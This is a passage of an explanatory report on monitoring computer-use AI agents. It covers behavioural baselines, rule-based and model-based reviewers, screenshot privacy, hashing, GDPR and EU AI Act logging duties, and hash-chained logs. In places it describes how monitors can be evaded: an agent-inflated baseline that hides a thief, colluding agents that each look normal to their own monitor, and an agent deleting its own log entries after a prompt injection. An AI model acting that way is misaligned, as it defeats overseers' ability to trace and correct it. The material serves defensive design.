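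Inspecting the system works best soon after the action. By the next morning, someone may have changed the folder's membership or deleted the file.

### Alice's baseline after the agent arrives

Some security software learns a behavioural baseline, meaning what is normal for each account, and raises an alert when behaviour changes. The baseline might cover working hours, the applications used or the number of files uploaded per day. If an agent works under a person's account, the baseline mixes that person's behaviour with the agent's.

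Suppose that Alice uploads an average of 10 files a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the software raises an alert above the average plus three standard deviations:

10 + 3 × 3 = 19 files

Her agent then starts uploading 40 more files every other day. At first the software reports Alice for working unusually fast, and the security team learns to ignore the alerts. Once the new pattern is part of the baseline, the average is 30 files and the standard deviation about 20:

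30 + 3 × 20 = 90 files

A thief with Alice's password could now take 80 files on a day when the agent was idle without the software raising an alert. Before the agent started work, 20 files would have triggered one. These numbers are invented, and the real effect would depend on the agent's work and the software's method. Conversely, if the agent stops for a week, Alice may appear to have stopped working.

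Separate baselines for Alice and the agent work better, and they are much easier to keep if the agent has its own account. If they share an account, the software needs the action log to separate their events, and events of unknown origin should go into neither baseline. Guessing who caused them would gradually mix the two patterns again.

Judging an agent against its own normal behaviour requires suitable records. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that learns the order in which an agent normally uses its tools and turns those patterns into rules for spotting unusual runs. The rules become more complete as the system observes more normal work, so a new but legitimate task may look wrong at first. For a computer-use agent, the log would also have to name the controls the agent used, because a sequence of entries that all read "click" has very little structure to learn.

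*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a group of agents can behave abnormally while each one looks normal to its own monitoring system. For example, if an agent in a click farm had clicked ten advertisements a day since its first day, its behaviour would match its own baseline.

### Rules, baselines and model reviewers

| Method | What it needs | Harm it can miss | Likely false alarm |
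| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | A known harm and a record that reveals it | The same harm by another route | A permitted exception |
| Statistical baseline | A history of comparable work by one known actor | Gradual change, or misuse already present in the history | A new project or an updated agent |
| Model reviewer | The instruction, the actions, what the agent saw and a definition of harm | Effects outside the recording, or harm described as authorised | An unusual step that helps the task |

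A rule takes little compute, gives consistent results, and produces alerts that are easy to explain. But Setia and colleagues note that a rule that checks one location for a stolen file will miss it if the agent saves it under a different name. In four tests where the instruction did not specify the target, the fixed checks caught one harm, and the model that inspected the system caught all four.

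Model reviewers take longer and cost more. DeAction added about seven seconds to each step in live tests, or a quarter of the total time. Setia and colleagues don't recommend running their system inspector continuously, because it is expensive and its results vary. They suggest using it on a wide range of test tasks and writing fixed rules based on the harms it finds.

A company could apply rules to every action, use baselines to pick out unusual accounts, and have a model review those accounts along with a random sample of others. Without the random sample, the model would review only what the rules and baselines had already flagged. A person should make the final decision about fault. If Alice's manager told her over lunch to share the budget, the conversation would not be recorded, so someone should ask her before treating the upload as misconduct.

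## Limiting, protecting and keeping the records

An investigator trying to decide whether Alice's agent uploaded budget.xlsx by mistake would like to see everything that was on her screen. But a record that detailed also contains much that has nothing to do with the agent. The company has to decide, preferably before the agent's first run, what to capture, who can look at it and when to delete it.

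### What full capture collects

Suppose the harness saves an image before and after every action. A task with 300 actions would produce up to 600 images of Alice's screen, and monitoring software might add her keystrokes. Together they could contain:

- passwords that she types or that a page displays
- private messages, such as a notification from her partner that appears for three seconds
- health data, such as a hospital appointment in her calendar or signs that she uses a screen reader
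- colleagues' information, such as salaries in an open spreadsheet or faces in a video call
- her working habits, including when she starts, how fast she types and how often she takes a break

Colleagues may not even know that an agent is running on the computer that displays their messages.

The model's provider may hold a second copy of the screenshots. According to Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, the company deletes commercial customers' screenshots from its systems within 30 days by default, and keeps them until then to help enforce its usage policy. If Alice's employer deletes its own images after a week, the provider could still have them for about three more weeks.

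### Detailed records and continuous capture

The best argument for detailed records is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. In Microsoft's example, an agent makes an unexpected change, and the team can't tell whether it misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. A screenshot might quickly show which of these happened. If a web page contained a prompt injection, whoever wrote it may have removed it by the next day, so the screenshot could be the only evidence left. Detailed records can also protect Alice, because without them a reader of the file-sharing service's entry would blame her.

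The best argument against continuous capture is that it records people all day to explain rare events. The company would hold months of recordings of Alice's work, including hours when no agent was running. Anyone who stole the archive could get both her passwords and the budget. Managers might start using the recordings for other purposes, such as comparing how long people take for lunch.

The first argument justifies recording the agent's runs, but it is a much weaker reason to record the rest of Alice's day. A sensible default is to start recording when a run begins, pause when a person takes control and resume when the agent does. This leaves gaps like the 70 seconds at Harlow's supplier portal, when the action log couldn't show whether Alice edited prices.xlsx. Such a gap is usually worth accepting, because avoiding it would mean recording Alice as she logs in.

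### Screenshots, masks, events and hashes

| Form of capture | What it can later prove | What it leaves unknown | Main privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full screenshot | What the screen displayed at that moment | Activity behind the front window | Exposes everything visible |
| Masked screenshot | The layout and the unmasked controls | Whatever was under the mask | The masking software misses something |
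| Structured event | That the harness recorded a particular action, control and time | What else was on the screen | File names and working hours |
| Hash | That a file or value matches one the investigator already has | The contents, if no copy survives | Someone guesses a short value |

A harness should cover sensitive areas of an image with solid blocks before saving it, because blurred text is sometimes recoverable. The log should also record where the blocks were added. Otherwise an investigator might think the model saw a blank box when it had received the full image.

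Masking can hide the cause of an error. For example, a rule that masks chat notifications would also mask the notification that slid over the "Upload" button and received the agent's click.

For routine work, structured events and file hashes are often enough to show that the agent uploaded budget.xlsx, but they are much less useful for explaining why it did so. A company could add masked screenshots for a short period and keep full ones only for steps such as payments, deletions and uploads to people outside the company.

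### Recovering a value from its hash

Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but an attacker can hash a list of guesses and check whether any result matches a hash in the log. For example, if the log contains the hash of Alice's salary, which is a whole number of euros up to 200,000, the attacker can find the salary by hashing all 200,000 possibilities.

Searching N possible values at r guesses a second takes at most N / r seconds. The times below assume one billion guesses a second, which a modern graphics card can exceed for common hash functions.

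| Value | Possibilities | Longest search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 0.00001 seconds |
| Salary | 200,000 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 11-digit customer reference | 100 billion | 100 seconds |
| Random 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Length doesn't help if the value is predictable. A 30-character password that appears on a list of stolen passwords will be guessed as quickly as any other entry on the list. An attacker could also find the salary in a hashed standard letter by hashing a version with every possible salary, provided the rest of the file was identical.

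Adding a random number, called a salt, before hashing stops attackers from using a table that they prepared earlier. It doesn't stop them from guessing if the salt is stored next to the hash. A keyed hash is better:

tag = HMAC(k, value)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash function with a secret key. An attacker who has the log but not the key can't test guesses. If the spreadsheet's log and the database's log use the same key, an investigator can still match a customer reference between them. The company must store the key away from the logs, because anyone with both can test guesses. Equal values also produce equal outputs, so a reader could tell that two employees earn the same salary without knowing what it is.

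Passwords are best left out altogether. An investigator may need to know that someone entered one, but hardly ever what it was.

### Duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers screenshots and logs that relate to an identifiable person. If the company replaces Alice's name with a number but can link the number back to her, the law still covers her records.

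Article 5(1)(c) sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A company must therefore define the purpose first, and "finding out what an agent did after an incident" justifies collecting far less than "security" might seem to. The data must also be adequate, because a log with so little detail that it leads a company to blame the wrong person does not protect anyone's privacy.

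Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organization responsible must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. For agent tracking, it should explain why a less intrusive form of capture wouldn't be enough.

Using the records for a new purpose can also be unlawful. *Exploitation du fichier de journalisation informatique à des fins probatoires*, by the law firm CMS, discusses a French case in which an employer checked an employee's activity using computer logs it had collected for another purpose, without his consent. The higher court held that the evidence was unlawful and that the appeal court had misapplied the law. CMS calls the decision curious and says it is uncertain how widely it applies. Even so, a company that might use agent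 logs in disciplinary cases should decide this before collecting them and tell its staff.

The EU may change some of these rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law.

### The French regulator's decision on screen capture

On 19 December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) says the company used monitoring software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. According to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), the software counted a period as inactive if the employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes.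 It also measured time on websites the company had classed as productive or unproductive, and regularly took screenshots.

Proportionality means weighing the intrusion against what the employer is trying to achieve. As Hogan Lovells explains the decision, the CNIL found that the system breached data minimisation because it led to almost permanent surveillance. The company's wish to supervise people working from home was not a good enough reason. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, also lists the articles on informing people, security and impact assessments among those cited in the case. (The fine covered two cameras that continuously recorded images and sound as well, so it wasn't a penalty for the screenshots alone.)

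The CNIL's decision concerned software that measured people, while a company that captures only its agent's runs has a narrower purpose. But if the agent works in Alice's session, the screenshots can also show her messages and work. The CNIL's reasoning suggests that the company couldn't justify taking screenshots of her all day by calling the system "agent monitoring".

An agent also makes inactivity counts even less meaningful, because its synthetic input in Alice's session could make her look busy while she was at lunch. If the agent had its own session, she could look idle while supervising it.

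### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has specific rules on logs and on informing workers, but they apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk. That classification depends on a system's intended use, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it operates a mouse and keyboard. The intended use of any AI system that monitors the agent also affects how that system is classed.

The employment section of the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the high-risk example of a law firm's system that scores associates on billing hours and email responsiveness and allocates work accordingly. In another example, a courier company's system that follows parcels and reports problems only to the employee in charge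 is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

By analogy, a tool that alerts Alice when her agent clicks the wrong button is probably outside this category. If it also gave her manager a score for how well she supervises the agent, the tool would probably be in the category. The agent itself could be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants.

The Commission's guidance on classification may still change. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 June.

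For high-risk systems, the main duties are as follows:

- **Recording:** Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the purposes, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention screenshots.
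- **Keeping logs:** The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that an organisation using the system must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, especially data protection law.
- **Informing workers:** Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

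*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many failures come from unclear delegation and oversight. That is a reason to record handovers and approvals, which a company can do without taking more screenshots.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to:

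- 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses in Annex III, including employment
- 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so agents may not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The GDPR already applies, and the Omnibus leaves it in force alongside the AI Act.

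### Access, storage and clocks

Few people need to see screenshots. A support engineer can usually work from structured events, and an investigator can open the images for one run after recording a case number and a reason. Requiring a second person's approval would make casual browsing harder. The system should log each viewing under the viewer's named account so that users can find out who looked at their screens.

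The agent shouldn't be able to change its own log. If the harness stores the log in Alice's documents folder and the agent can run commands under her account, the agent could delete entries by accident or after a prompt injection. The harness should send each entry promptly to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but can't edit or delete them. If the connection fails, the harness can queue entries locally, though they are easier to alter until they are sent.

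Computers should synchronise their clocks with a common time source and record how far off each clock may be. If one clock is accurate to within e₁ and another to within e₂, an investigator can be sure of the order of two events, one timestamped by each clock, only if the timestamps differ by more than e₁ + e₂. If both clocks are accurate to within 50 milliseconds, a click and an upload with timestamps 80 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order.

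### Deletion

A company doesn't have to keep every kind of record for the same time. It might keep screenshots for two weeks, structured events for six months and the records of a confirmed incident until any dispute is over. (If the AI Act's six-month rule applies, the company first needs to establish whether the screenshots count as part of the system's logs.)

CNIL's *Référentiel durées de conservation gestion des ressources humaines* (2026) uses a similar division for staff records. After a contract ends, an employer can move certain records into a separate archive if the law requires it or if they may be needed as evidence, but only until the time limit for legal claims expires. For agent logs, this would mean setting aside the runs connected with an incident and continuing to delete the rest on schedule, since keeping everything in case of a dispute would defeat the purpose of a limit.

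Deletion has to reach backups, exported files and copies on investigators' laptops. The company should also record what it deleted, when and under which rule, or someone may later mistake a routine deletion for tampering.

### Integrity checks and their limits

A hash chain can reveal changes to a log. Each entry eₙ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to another computer. An investigator can then tell if the chain was rewritten or its last entries were removed, at least for entries logged before the most recent copy was sent.

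The company can delete a screenshot and still check the chain if each entry contains the screenshot's hash instead of the image. If the company also combines the image with a random number before hashing, and later deletes both together, nobody can afterwards test guesses about what the image contained.

These checks show that a record hasn't changed since the system protected it, but not that the record was true or complete at the time. If the harness logged "OK" for a click that opened a chat message, the chain will preserve that "OK", along with any wrong timestamp, mistaken link to Alice or mask over the decisive part of the screen.

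A hash chain also can't restore an event that no program captured. Suppose the harness's logger crashes at 14:31 and restarts at 14:33, and the agent uploads budget.xlsx at 14:32. The next entry links to the one from 14:31, and every hash is correct. If the logger normally wrote a "still running" entry every ten seconds, the missing entries would reveal the two-minute gap, and the file-sharing service's entry would show that an upload happened during it. The investigator would still have no screenshot or record of the requested action for that upload, and would have to mark its cause as unknown unless another record explained it.
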